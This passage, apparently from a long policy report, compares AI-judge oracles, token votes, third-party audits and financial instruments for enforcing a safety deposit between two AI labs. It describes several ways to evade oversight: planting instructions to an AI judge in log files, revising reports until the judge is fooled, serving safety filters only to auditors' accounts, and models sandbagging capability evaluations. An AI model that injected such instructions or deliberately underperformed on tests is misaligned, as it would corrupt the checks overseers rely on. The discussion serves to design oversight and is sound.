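Kota therefore suggests accepting only the answers in the top row, which cover 47 percent of the questions, and sending the rest to people.

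With 500 million dollars at stake, an AI judge that was right 83 percent of the time, whether or not the lab had cheated, would deter cheating. But an honest lab would expect to lose 85 million dollars a year to wrongful forfeits, so no lab would sign the agreement. At 97.87 percent accuracy, the expected loss would fall to about 11 million dollars a year.

A judge seems unlikely to reach that level on a safety commitment. Weighted voting was right on only 58 percent of the 50 questions about companies. An earlier test, Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development*, covered 1,660 Polymarket outcomes. Kota reports that the test's GPT-4o system got 99.7 percent of the sports questions right but only about 84 percent of the political ones. A dispute about Lab A's safeguards would have little in common with the sports questions.

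These models are now old. Most date from 2024, and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025. Published tests of 2026 models on the same kind of task are hard to find, but newer models would probably misread fewer rules and confuse fewer dates.

A better model can't make up for missing evidence, however. One of Kota's questions was whether the S&P 500 share index had passed 6,699.99 by the end of 2025. It had, but all three models answered "No" because the search returned only forecasts from 2023 and 2024. Lab A could exploit this by withholding records. If the question is "Did Lab A run the model without its filter?", a model given no records would answer "No", and the lab would get its money back. To apply the rule that a withheld record counts as a breach, the labs should instead ask "Do the records show that the filter was running from the first customer request?"

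### When a lab builds the judge

The companies that would sign an agreement like this also build the most capable models. If Lab A's model judged Lab A, the company could train it to be lenient, or might have biased it unintentionally by training it on years of the company's own publicity. Lab B's model might be too harsh on a competitor. A third lab's model might not be neutral either, because that lab competes with both and might one day be judged by a model that one of them built. Nobody seems to have measured how far a model would favour its maker in a case like this.

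Hall thinks tampering with a judge's training data would be expensive, uncertain to work and possible only long in advance. That is true for an outsider, but Lab A controls its own training and would know about the agreement from the day it signed. Hall also points out that someone could bribe the people who run a model, though not the model itself.

An impartial judge could still reach the wrong verdict if a party controlled what it read. Hall describes a prediction market on the war in Ukraine that depended on an online map, which someone allegedly edited to change the result. Lab A wouldn't need to tamper with an outside source, because most of the evidence would be its own records. It could also hide instructions to the judge in a log file. Tomašev and colleagues warn that AI agents may obey commands that an attacker has planted in a web page or database. Software can remove some planted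 commands, but misleading arguments are much harder to filter out because honest labs will submit arguments too.

Announcing the judge in advance makes it easier to fool. Lab A could write a safety report, run the judge on it in private, and keep revising until the judge returned "kept". If each of 20 drafts had an independent 10 percent chance of fooling the judge, at least one would succeed with a probability of about 88 percent. Real drafts would resemble one another, so the chance would be lower, but Lab A could try thousands of drafts.

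Tomašev and colleagues would keep the details of oversight secret from the agents it covers, to prevent this sort of gaming. Hall would publish everything, so that nobody can change the rules later. The labs could combine these approaches by agreeing on ten models and a prompt before signing, then having the program pick three of the models at random after all the evidence was submitted. Lab A would then have to write a report that could fool most of the ten. Kota's results suggest this would be easier than it sounds, because models often make the same mistakes.

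### What would make an AI judge safer

Using judges from several makers limits the harm that one biased model can do. If two votes out of three are enough, Lab A's model could still decide the verdict when the other two disagree. If the verdict has to be unanimous, Lab A's model could only send the case to human arbitrators.

The labs would also want proof that the agreed model had judged the case. Attested hardware could provide it, but Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) note in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that such tools can't show that the data were true. Full attestation also requires the owner to share the model, which in practice means using an open model that anyone can download. Shumailov and colleagues note that attackers can more easily prepare misleading inputs in private when a model is open. A closed model makes this harder, but the labs would have to trust the company that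 runs it, and that company might withdraw the agreed version before the year ended.

Publishing an AI model's reasoning would help people find its mistakes. *Cognitive oracles* (Esposito, Bruschi and Sciuto, 2026) describes an oracle that uses satellite photographs to check whether a company's trees are still standing. It produces a cryptographic proof that the agreed model ran, along with a map of the parts of the image that affected the answer. If someone disputes the result, a human jury sees the map. The researchers tested the design only with small image models, and they warn that attackers can manipulate explanations as well as answers. A language model's written reasons may not reflect how it reached its verdict, but an arbitrator could still look up each log entry they cite.

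If people vote on disputed cases, an AI model could write a report before the vote. *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles*, by Gensyn, a company promoting the idea, argues that this would let the system require a larger majority to settle a dispute, which would make the system harder to manipulate. But a larger majority would also be easier for Lab A to block. If UMA raised its threshold to 80 percent, just over 20 percent of the votes could block a verdict, compared with just over 35 percent now.

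Under Kota's rule, people would decide more than half of even the ordinary questions, and very likely a contested claim about Lab A too. The cost would be a serious drawback for a betting site with thousands of markets. Kota puts the price of UMA's own AI resolver at about half a cent per question. Cheap verdicts may also suit the small deals that AI agents make with one another. The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026) reports on a shared standard for settling disputes over such deals.

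The two labs have only two claims a year, so they could pay three arbitrators to spend a month on each for a tiny fraction of the deposits. An AI model would be more useful for searching millions of log entries and showing the arbitrators the hour when the filter stopped running than for judging the claims.

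## How do conventional audits settle the question, and what keeps auditors honest?

Before people or AI models can give a verdict on Lab A, somebody has to collect evidence inside the company. In finance, auditors do this. They read records that the public never sees, then sign an opinion that outsiders can rely on. An auditor could check the private logs that UMA's voters can't read. The main weakness of audits is that the company being audited usually chooses and pays the auditor.

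### What an auditor would do at Lab A

An audit starts with a standard to check against. Safety frameworks are often too vague for this, so Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, suggest translating each commitment into "controls", specific measures that an outsider can test. For Lab A's filter, the controls might be that the release system will not serve the model without the filter, two engineers approve every exemption, and an alarm sounds if the filter stops. The auditor then tests a random selection of controls. A lab could document all three controls and still launch without the filter, so the auditor should also check the filter's logs for launch day.

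Next, the auditor needs access. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write that this could include the models, training records, internal risk assessments, meeting minutes and interviews with staff. To protect secrets, the auditors might work at the lab's offices or on monitored computers, and the lab might show its most sensitive files to only a few of them. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw the unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can. This matches the two labs' rule that a withheld record counts as a breach.

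Auditors can't check everything, so they do much of their work by sampling. At Lab A, they might repeat some of the cyber tests to see whether they get the same scores, trace a few release decisions from the first email to the final approval, and ask engineers from different teams what happened on launch day. Lab A would then read a draft of the findings, correct factual errors, and supply any evidence the auditors had missed. The auditors would record its objections, and an arbitrator would settle any remaining disputes.

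Finally, the auditor signs an opinion that states what the audit covered, what it found and how confident the auditor is. The opinion may be less definite than "kept" or "broken". Financial auditors, for example, can approve a company's accounts with reservations, or decline to give an opinion because they have too little evidence. The two labs would have to decide in advance what the program does with the deposit in each case.

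### How sure the auditor can be

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much an audit could have missed. (Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test AI systems, so they have an interest in seeing more audits.)

| Level | Time | What the auditor can examine | What could still go unnoticed | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and a small number of internal documents | Any deliberate concealment, and gaps between the documents and what staff really do | 300,000 to 600,000 dollars |
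| 2: Moderate | Months | Some of the models' inner workings, samples of training and testing logs, records of decisions, and staff from several departments | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud | 1 million dollars or more |
| 3: High | Several years | Every model, system, process and decision, with continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
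| 4: Very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, tests of the hardware and surprise inspections by several independent teams | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only the first level achievable. They expected the second to be ready by the middle of the year, and thought the third and fourth might be possible during 2027 if companies and governments invested in them soon. One of the earliest audits they place at the first level is a review by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, of Anthropic's report on the risk of its models committing sabotage.

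A first-level audit would be almost useless against a dishonest Lab A, because the auditors take most of what the company tells them at face value. A second-level audit would probably catch a careless lab, because the auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves and confirm that the model they tested is the one customers are using. But they still assume the company isn't actively deceiving them, which is risky when the company has 500 million dollars to lose.

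The third level is meant to catch most concealment. It may be more practical for the two labs than it appears in the table, because they don't need an opinion on everything Lab A does. They could give the auditors complete access to the release system and the filter logs, and much less access to Lab A's research.

However, a narrow audit can be right about what it examined and still give a false picture of the company, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. The auditor might miss a favoured customer whose requests bypassed the filter, or an engineer might loosen the filter's settings a week after the audit. Even an audit of a few safeguards would therefore have to cover every version of the model and every server that runs it.

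Today's assessments fall well short of this. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators had no more access than ordinary users, and that testing rarely lasted more than a few weeks. The evaluators mostly examined models and rarely looked at how the company made decisions. They usually worked under confidential contracts, reported on a single point in time, and depended on the company's goodwill for access to its next model. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of any leading lab's safety culture.

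### Who reviews, and who learns the result

Homewood and colleagues consider a more limited review, in which an outsider checks whether a lab follows its own safety framework but not whether the framework is good. This is close to what the two labs need. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had promised to commission such reviews.

No existing type of firm has all the necessary skills. The four largest accounting firms, known as the Big Four, have long experience of compliance work and of keeping secrets, but know little about advanced AI. Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research have the opposite strengths. Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest combining them, and offer three packages:

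| | Minimal | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluator | A Big Four firm and experts in each field |
| What they examine | Organisation charts, board minutes and public statements | Internal reports and procedures as well, and interviews with staff | Day-to-day operations and technical systems as well |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary of the findings |
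| What the lab does about a breach | Delays nothing | Delays some actions until it has fixed a few key problems | Delays some actions until it complies in key areas |

Only the comprehensive package would help the two labs much, because organisation charts can't show whether a filter was running. The labs could keep the detailed findings from the public, but whoever decides about the deposit would have to see them. This may rule out hiring a law firm, an option that Homewood and colleagues consider. They count it as an advantage that legal privilege can protect what the lawyers find, but Lab A might then be able to withhold the evidence the arbitrators need, unless it gave up that protection before signing.

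Employees may also withhold information from a reviewer. Homewood and colleagues point to research suggesting that staff fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, or stay silent together when they share in the company's success. Many of Lab A's engineers might own shares in it. The contract's protection for whistleblowers should also cover what staff tell the auditors.

### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid the auditors

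The best test of whether auditors tell the truth comes from Gujarat, an Indian state that has required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit since 1996. Each plant hires an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and sends the readings to the state regulator. The regulator recertifies audit teams every two years, no firm can audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who files false reports can lose its certificate. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

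Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly put about half of the plants under new rules:

| | Usual rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a price it negotiated | A central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees |
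| Who checked the readings | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, which measured a random 20 percent again without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on accuracy |

Near the end of the experiment, the researchers sent the colleges to a sample of plants audited under the usual rules. The auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants met the legal limit for soot and dust from boiler chimneys, but the colleges found that only 41 percent did. The auditors' figures also clustered suspiciously, with 73 percent just under the limit, compared with 19 percent of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

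The new rules cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at plants that hadn't hired them. So the improvement didn't come just from attracting more honest auditors.

Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary), mostly because the dirtiest plants put less waste into the water. But the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, probably because of how the regulator applied penalties. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in fewer than 10 percent of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 percent of cases where it was over ten times the limit. Honest audits changed behaviour where a serious penalty was likely, and an automatic deposit is one way to make sure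 a penalty follows.

Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, although the researchers didn't randomize it separately. They doubt that higher pay would have helped much without the repeat measurements, since auditors could simply have kept the extra money. They also warn that the colleges might have started colluding with auditors if the scheme had lasted longer. The reform cost about 1,300 dollars per plant, and the researchers tentatively estimate its benefits at 7,300 dollars per plant.

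### What the two labs could copy

The Gujarat figures give a rough idea of how much auditors' incentives could affect the size of the deposit. Under the usual rules, about 44 percent of the colleges' readings were over the legal limit, but only about 16 percent of the auditors' readings were, so the auditors reported roughly a third of the breaches. Under the new rules, they reported roughly six in seven. Suppose auditors of AI labs caught the same shares and wrongly accused 2 percent of honest labs, and Lab A stood to gain 100 million dollars by cheating. The smallest deposit that would make honesty more profitable than cheating would be about 300 million dollars under the usual rules and about 120 million under the new ones. A lab's safeguards are much harder to measure than a chimney's emissions, so AI auditors would probably catch fewer breaches, but the comparison shows how much smaller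 the deposit could be if labs didn't hire their own auditors.

When they sign, the two labs could pay the audit fees into a shared fund and have a neutral body draw the auditors by lot from an approved list. Repeat checks would need more adjustment because there would be only two audits a year. Checking 20 percent of them would mean one repeat check every two and a half years, which is too rare to keep auditors honest. A second team could instead recheck part of every audit, and the fund could pay the first team a bonus if the results matched.

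The second team would have a harder job than the engineering colleges, which could return to a plant a week or two later and measure the same chimney. Nobody can go back to March and see whether Lab A's filter was running. The second team could only examine the same records again, so both teams might accept a well-forged log.

### Arthur Andersen and the valuable client

Homewood and colleagues note that one reason to trust well-known auditors is that they have a reputation to protect. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had one of the best reputations. It audited Enron, an American energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and overstating its profits. The scandal also destroyed Arthur Andersen.

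Brundage and colleagues report that Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen was therefore checking work it had helped design, and the staff who handled the account had incentives to keep Enron happy. The firm as a whole had far more to lose from a scandal than it earned from Enron, but that didn't protect investors.

The United States responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which restricted the consulting auditors could do for their clients and created a board to inspect auditors. But companies still hire their own auditors, and the board's inspectors have repeatedly complained of carelessness and box-ticking in audits.

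Capture could be worse in AI because there are so few clients. In other fields, a common warning sign is that one client provides more than 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could always stay below this, since only a handful of companies build the most advanced models. Lab A could influence its auditor without offering anything that looked like a bribe, just by mentioning that it was planning a large consulting contract for next year. The labs could forbid such contracts, and stop the auditors from taking jobs at either lab, for several years after the audit.

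### Volkswagen and the recognisable test

An honest auditor can still get the wrong answer if the company knows when it is being tested. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the discrepancy in 2014 by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable testing equipment, and the US Environmental Protection Agency made the deception public the following year.

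Lab A could do the same thing with much less effort. If it knew which accounts belonged to the auditors, it could run the filter only for those accounts. The auditors should therefore do as the West Virginia researchers did and test the product in normal use, through accounts they open under other names and pay for like any customer. Lab A's terms of service might forbid this, and its security team might block anyone who kept asking for help with cyberattacks. Brundage and colleagues want labs to promise not to punish good-faith testers, and the two labs could write that promise into their contract.

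The cyber rating is harder to protect, because the model might recognise the test. Brundage and colleagues say auditors must look for "sandbagging", in which a system deliberately performs below its ability. A model that did this could score below "High" without anyone at Lab A intending it. The auditors would need at least second-level access to look for signs of sandbagging in the model's inner workings.

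### What the law requires

No American state will require outside audits of AI labs' safety practices before 2028. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will make large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). But neither New York nor California requires an independent audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out.

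An Illinois law enacted in July 2026, SB 315, requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the developer must hand over everything the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents it has published.

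The law deals with some of the conflicts of interest that ruined Andersen. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which describes the bill before it became law, reports that the fee could be the only financial connection between the auditor and the developer, and that it couldn't depend on the result. But the developer still hires the auditor, so an auditor who wants the job again next year has a reason to be lenient even if this year's fee is fixed. That incentive was part of what went wrong in Gujarat.

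The two labs couldn't simply tie their deposits to the Illinois audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the auditor as deciding whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law. A lab that ran its filter all year except on launch day might pass. The public will also see only a "high-level summary", which the developer must publish within 30 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The labs could agree to give their arbitrators the full report and pay the same auditor to answer more specific questions during the same visit.

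Brundage and colleagues explain that companies which sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models must have independent outsiders evaluate their models, including after release. Signing is voluntary, but regulators presume that companies which sign comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta and the Chinese developers hadn't signed as of January 2026. Companies that sign are also excused from outside evaluation if they can't find qualified evaluators, which is a significant exception while there are so few. An evaluation of how dangerous a model is doesn't necessarily show whether the company kept its promises about safeguards.

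### Evaluators who stay inside the lab

An annual audit could easily miss a filter that was off for a week in March. An evaluator who worked at Lab A all year would have a better chance of noticing. The law that Dario Amodei proposed in November 2026 would require the leading labs to admit such evaluators. It would also make risk assessments and outside testing mandatory, and let the government block risky training. Amodei also wanted labs to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

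Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The phrase usually means an industry has bent regulation to its advantage, for example by supporting rules that smaller competitors can't afford. The cost of the evaluators alone doesn't support this charge very well. Even an audit costing several million dollars a year would be around 1 percent of revenue for a company that earned $500 million, the threshold in California's law. Other parts of the plan could affect competition much more. A leading lab might benefit if the government could block a rival's training run, especially if the leading lab had helped write the criteria.

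The evaluators could also be captured, because they would share offices with Lab A's staff, depend on them for explanations, and perhaps hope to work there one day. In aviation, for example, American regulators let Boeing employees certify much of the company's work on the regulators' behalf, and by the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing was approving 96 percent of the parts. Two of these aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Brundage and colleagues cite internal surveys in which 39 percent of the employees who did this certification felt undue pressure from management, and 29 percent feared consequences if they reported a safety problem.

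Outside evaluators would be in a stronger position than those employees, because Lab A couldn't fire them. But if they were there only because the lab had invited them, it could ask them to leave. The two labs could guarantee the evaluators' access for the whole agreement and treat any attempt to remove them as a breach. The labs could also rotate the evaluators every few months, though each new team would need time to learn Lab A's systems.

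### Too few auditors and too little time

Money is a minor obstacle for the two labs, since a 5 million dollar audit would equal 1 percent of Lab A's deposit. Finding people to do the audit would be much harder. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on safety evaluations of the most advanced AI at specialist organisations and government institutes. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. Many other experts own shares in the labs. Brundage and colleagues would bar anyone with a direct stake in a lab from leading its audit, but would let them help if they disclosed the stake, because excluding them might leave too few people.

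The shortage also weakens the lesson from Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year. If only three firms in the world can audit Lab A properly, choosing among them at random offers much less protection, because the lab can stay on good terms with all three. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers to do some of the work. An accounting firm could also lead the audit and hire specialists for the technical parts.

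The deadline is also tight, because the oracle has to report within sixty days of the end of the twelve months, a second-level audit takes months, and Lab A would need a chance to reply to the draft. If the auditors started only after the year ended, they would either miss the deadline or skip much of the work. The labs should appoint them before the agreement starts, so that they can collect records throughout the year and use the sixty days afterward for the reply and the opinion.

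Even a qualified firm with time to spare might turn the job down, because it could earn a million dollars for an opinion that costs Lab A 500 million, and Lab A might then sue. Brundage and colleagues warn that fear of being sued may lead auditors to refuse to examine the riskiest systems, and they favour limited legal protection for those who follow professional standards. Without waiting for a new law, the two labs could promise in the contract not to sue an auditor over an honest mistake, and set aside part of the shared fund to pay the auditor's legal costs if either lab broke that promise.

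## How do oracles and audits compare, and can they be combined?

No single method gives the two labs everything they need:

| | Machine evidence | Token vote | AI judge | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to secret records | Signed logs, if Lab A set them up before launch | None | Whatever the labs agree to show it in confidence | Files, logs and staff, depending on the level of audit |
| Vague wording | Cannot interpret it | Voters choose the reading they expect others to choose | Gives an answer, but several models may make the same mistake | Auditors use their judgment and can state reservations |
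| Speed | Seconds or minutes for most checks | Two hours without a challenge on Polymarket's usual settings, four to six days with one | Minutes | Weeks for a basic audit, months for a thorough one |
| Cost | High to install, usually low per check | A $750 bond on Polymarket | About half a cent per question for UMA's own AI resolver | $300,000 to several million dollars |
| Who can corrupt it | Engineers with access to the machines | Anyone who can buy or bribe enough voters | The model's maker, or whoever supplies its evidence | A lab that chooses and pays its own auditor |
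| Right of appeal | Only if the contract adds one | None on UMA, larger juries on Kleros | Only if the contract adds one | The lab can answer a draft, then go to an arbitrator |
| Who suffers for a mistake | Usually nobody but the labs | UMA voters on the losing side, who forfeit 0.1 percent of their stake | Nobody but the labs | The auditor, through its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit |

Other fields have long made large payments based on reports. Two of their methods are particularly useful here: letters of credit, which pay when someone presents the right documents, and catastrophe bonds, which pay when a measurement crosses a threshold.

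### Letters of credit

A company selling goods abroad may not want to ship them before the buyer pays, and the buyer may not want to pay first. A letter of credit solves this by having a bank promise to pay the seller without examining the goods, as long as the seller hands over certain documents, such as a shipping receipt and an inspection certificate.

*Issuer's rights and obligations*, a section of New York's commercial code, requires a bank that issued a letter of credit to pay if the documents appear "on their face" to comply strictly with the letter's terms. The bank has up to seven business days to pay or to list the documents' faults, and it generally can't raise other faults later. It is not responsible for whether the seller kept to the underlying contract. In a 1925 case cited in *Fraud, Letters of Credit, and the UCC*, a New York court held that a bank had to pay if the documents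 conformed, even if it had reasonable doubts about the quality of the goods.

The New York State Senate's *Fraud and forgery* (2014) sets out a narrow exception for fraud. If a required document is forged or materially fraudulent, a bank acting in good faith can usually refuse to pay. The buyer can also ask a court to stop the payment, but the court must find that the buyer will probably prove the fraud, that anyone the delay might hurt has adequate protection, that the law on that kind of payment allows the order, and that the buyer meets the state's other conditions. Even then, some people who have already paid out money in good faith still get paid. FindLaw's *Letter of Credit Litigation* notes that the UCP, a widely used set of rules for letters of credit, has no such exception, though American courts apply theirs anyway.

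The two labs could borrow a drafting rule from letters of credit. Under New York law, a bank must ignore any condition in a letter of credit that doesn't name a document to prove it. "Lab A's filter was running" is such a condition, so the labs would have to name a document that proves it, such as an auditor's signed certificate.

The certificate could still be false. A letter of credit deliberately pays without checking whether the certificate is true, so that the seller gets its money promptly and the two companies can argue about the goods afterwards. Under the same arrangement, Lab A would lose $500 million first and try to recover it later. The labs also need their own version of the fraud exception, because someone who stole the auditor's signing key could produce a certificate that the program would accept, and if the program pays as soon as a certificate arrives, nobody has time to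 stop the payment.

### Catastrophe bonds

Investors who buy a catastrophe bond earn high interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. Many of these bonds pay out based on a physical measurement, so nobody has to assess the damage first. In November 2025, the World Bank (2025) announced that Jamaica would receive the full $150 million from its bond after Hurricane Melissa. The payment depended on the storm's path and central air pressure, which the US National Hurricane Center reported. A separate company, AIR Worldwide, calculated whether those measurements met the bond's terms.

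A year earlier, Hurricane Beryl had hit Jamaica, and the prime minister had declared the island a disaster area. The bond paid nothing because the air pressure narrowly missed the required level (Insurance Journal, 2025). Insurers use the term "basis risk" for this mismatch between the measurement and the loss.

A similar trigger for Lab A might be "more than 1,000 requests reached the model without passing through the filter". That would avoid arguments about whether the filter was adequate, but Lab A could do harm with 900 unfiltered requests and keep its deposit. Lab A could also influence the count, because it owns the servers that would count the requests. By contrast, the National Hurricane Center had no stake in Jamaica's bond, and nobody could weaken the storm to save the investors money.

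Some people have suggested catastrophe bonds for AI disasters, partly because the bonds' price might show how likely investors think a disaster is. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) is sceptical, because AI companies know far more about the risk than investors do. Somebody would still have to set standards and audit the companies before anyone could price the bonds.

### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

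The World Bank sold $320 million of pandemic bonds in 2017 and arranged another $105 million of cover with insurers, to help the world's poorest countries respond to outbreaks. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a payment for a coronavirus:

- At least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began.
- There had been at least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in the developing countries that the conditions covered.
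- More than one country had at least 20 deaths.
- Laboratories had confirmed more than 20 percent of cases.
- Cases in those developing countries were growing exponentially, by AIR Worldwide's calculation.

Covid-19 met all of these in the spring of 2020, but the money took much longer to arrive:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | China told the World Health Organization about the outbreak, which started the 12-week clock |
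| 31 March 2020 | Growth first met the condition, though AIR needed two weeks of data to confirm it |
| 9 April | AIR's report for an earlier period found that growth had not met the condition |
| 16 April | AIR's next report found that the outbreak had met every condition |
| 24 April | $63.34 million arrived from the insurers |
| 27 April | A committee divided $195.84 million among 64 countries |
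| 15 May | $132.51 million arrived from the bonds |
| 30 September | The last of the money had reached the countries |

The World Bank's *Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility* gives the dates on which the money arrived. Gulf Times reported the 9 April decision after Covid-19 had killed more than 100,000 people worldwide. When the outbreak met the conditions, the poorest countries had 4,653 reported cases. By 24 April they had 35,195, according to the World Bank (2020).

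The payment was less than half of the $425 million in cover, because the safer class of bonds and insurance could lose at most 16.67 percent of its value in a coronavirus outbreak. Bloomberg reported that investors lost all $95 million of the riskier bonds but only $37.5 million of the $225 million in safer ones. Donors had paid $107.2 million in premiums.

The bonds did worse on Ebola. *The devil's in the detail* (Tacheva, Brown and colleagues, 2025) explains that the outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo had killed about 1,700 people by July 2019, but the bonds paid nothing because too few people had died in a second country. A separate cash fund run by the same facility paid $61.4 million towards two Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of Congo. A committee decided those payments, and the money moved within days of its approval.

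The committee was more useful than the formula in that case, and probably faster. But the formula protected investors from a committee that might have been too generous, which is presumably one reason they bought the bonds. A lab with $500 million at stake would want similar protection. Still, the pandemic bonds, which the World Bank did not renew, show that a precise trigger can be slow and that the parties may regret its details once a real case arrives.

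### Sorting claims by their evidence

The labs can use different methods for different claims. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system called Recourse that sends claims down different routes. It is designed for AI agents that cause damage during a permitted task, for example by deleting too many rows from a database.

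Before the agent starts, its operator locks up a bond and registers a contract. The contract specifies what the agent may touch, how to repair any damage, which losses count, how to calculate compensation, and what evidence is acceptable. If something goes wrong, the system first tries to repair the damage, and the bond covers only the losses that remain.

If the evidence is strong and the payment follows from the contract by arithmetic, the claim goes to UMA and is paid unless someone challenges it. If the evidence is weak or the terms need judgment, arbitrators decide. Recourse excludes harm that nobody could measure or limit in advance, such as a leak of private data. For Lab A, the sorting might look like this:

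| Who vouches for the evidence | Example | Route under Recourse |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by repeating the check on public data | A blockchain record of when Lab A registered its safety report | Automatic, unless someone challenges it |
| An independent provider, by signing it | A cloud company's signed record of which filter ran | Automatic, unless someone challenges it |
| The operator's own software | Logs that Lab A's servers signed | Arbitration |
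| The person making the claim | Lab B's description of what its testers saw | Whatever the contract says should happen by default |

Most of the evidence about Lab A would fall in the bottom two rows. Bindschaedler and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tested Recourse on a database, a code repository and a simulated cloud service, all on machines they controlled. Their own software signed every record, so under Recourse's rules, claims based on those records would have gone to arbitration.

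In a simulation, Recourse cut uncompensated harm by about half compared with a system that only checked permissions and repaired damage. An ordinary escrow company that followed the same payment rule did exactly as well. The blockchain adds protection against an escrow company that refuses to pay or blocks a challenge.

The simulation also shows how much the automatic route depends on challengers. When people inflated their claims and nobody challenged them, the uncompensated loss was about five times as large. When challengers colluded, the system wrongly rejected 58 percent of claims.

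### Ways to combine them

The simplest combination is to use the auditor's signed opinion as the oracle's report, but then one firm controls $500 million, and nothing catches an honest mistake before the agreement acts on it.

The labs could appoint three auditors and require two of them to agree. Whether this helps depends on how good each one is. Suppose each auditor wrongly accuses 2 percent of honest labs, and the three make their mistakes independently:

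| Rule for reporting a breach | Breaches caught if each auditor catches 80 percent | Breaches caught if each catches 30 percent | Honest labs penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| One auditor decides | 80 percent | 30 percent | 2 percent |
| Two of three must agree | 90 percent | 22 percent | 0.1 percent |
| Any one of three is enough | 99 percent | 66 percent | 6 percent |

Requiring two of the three auditors to agree on a breach nearly eliminates wrongful forfeits. But if each auditor misses most breaches, this rule makes the oracle miss even more. The same forged log could also fool all three auditors, though Lab A would have to bribe two firms instead of one.

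Another possibility is to accept Lab A's own report unless someone challenges it, and pay for an audit only after a challenge. UMA saves a lot of work this way, because people rarely dispute a report. Bindschaedler and colleagues give a formula for how sure a challenger has to be before a challenge is worthwhile:

p* = (γ + c/b) ÷ (1 + γ)

Here b is the reporter's bond, γ is the challenger's bond as a fraction of b, and c is the cost of investigating. If Lab A posts a $1 million bond and an investigation costs $200,000, a challenger who must match the bond has to be at least 60 percent sure of winning to expect to break even. If the challenger's bond is only $100,000, 27 percent is enough, but a small bond also makes it cheaper to harass Lab A with weak challenges.

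A watchdog group would rarely be even 27 percent sure about a filter it can't see. With two claims a year, the labs would also save very little by skipping audits. Liu and colleagues find that review by a trusted operator can correct both mistakes and manipulation, and that its main drawback is the work of handling every market. That workload is a problem for Polymarket but would hardly matter for two labs.

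It would make more sense to audit both labs every year and allow challenges to the auditor's opinion. Challengers could respond to a draft or summary of the opinion, and Lab A's staff would know whether it was wrong. Challenges would go to the three arbitrators the labs chose before signing, and the losing side would pay the arbitrators' fees. This works like the second-tier review that Liu and colleagues propose, except that the arbitrators would rule before any money moved.

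If the labs also held the deposits for a second year, late evidence would go straight to the arbitrators, because the audit would already be over.

### The same breach under three designs

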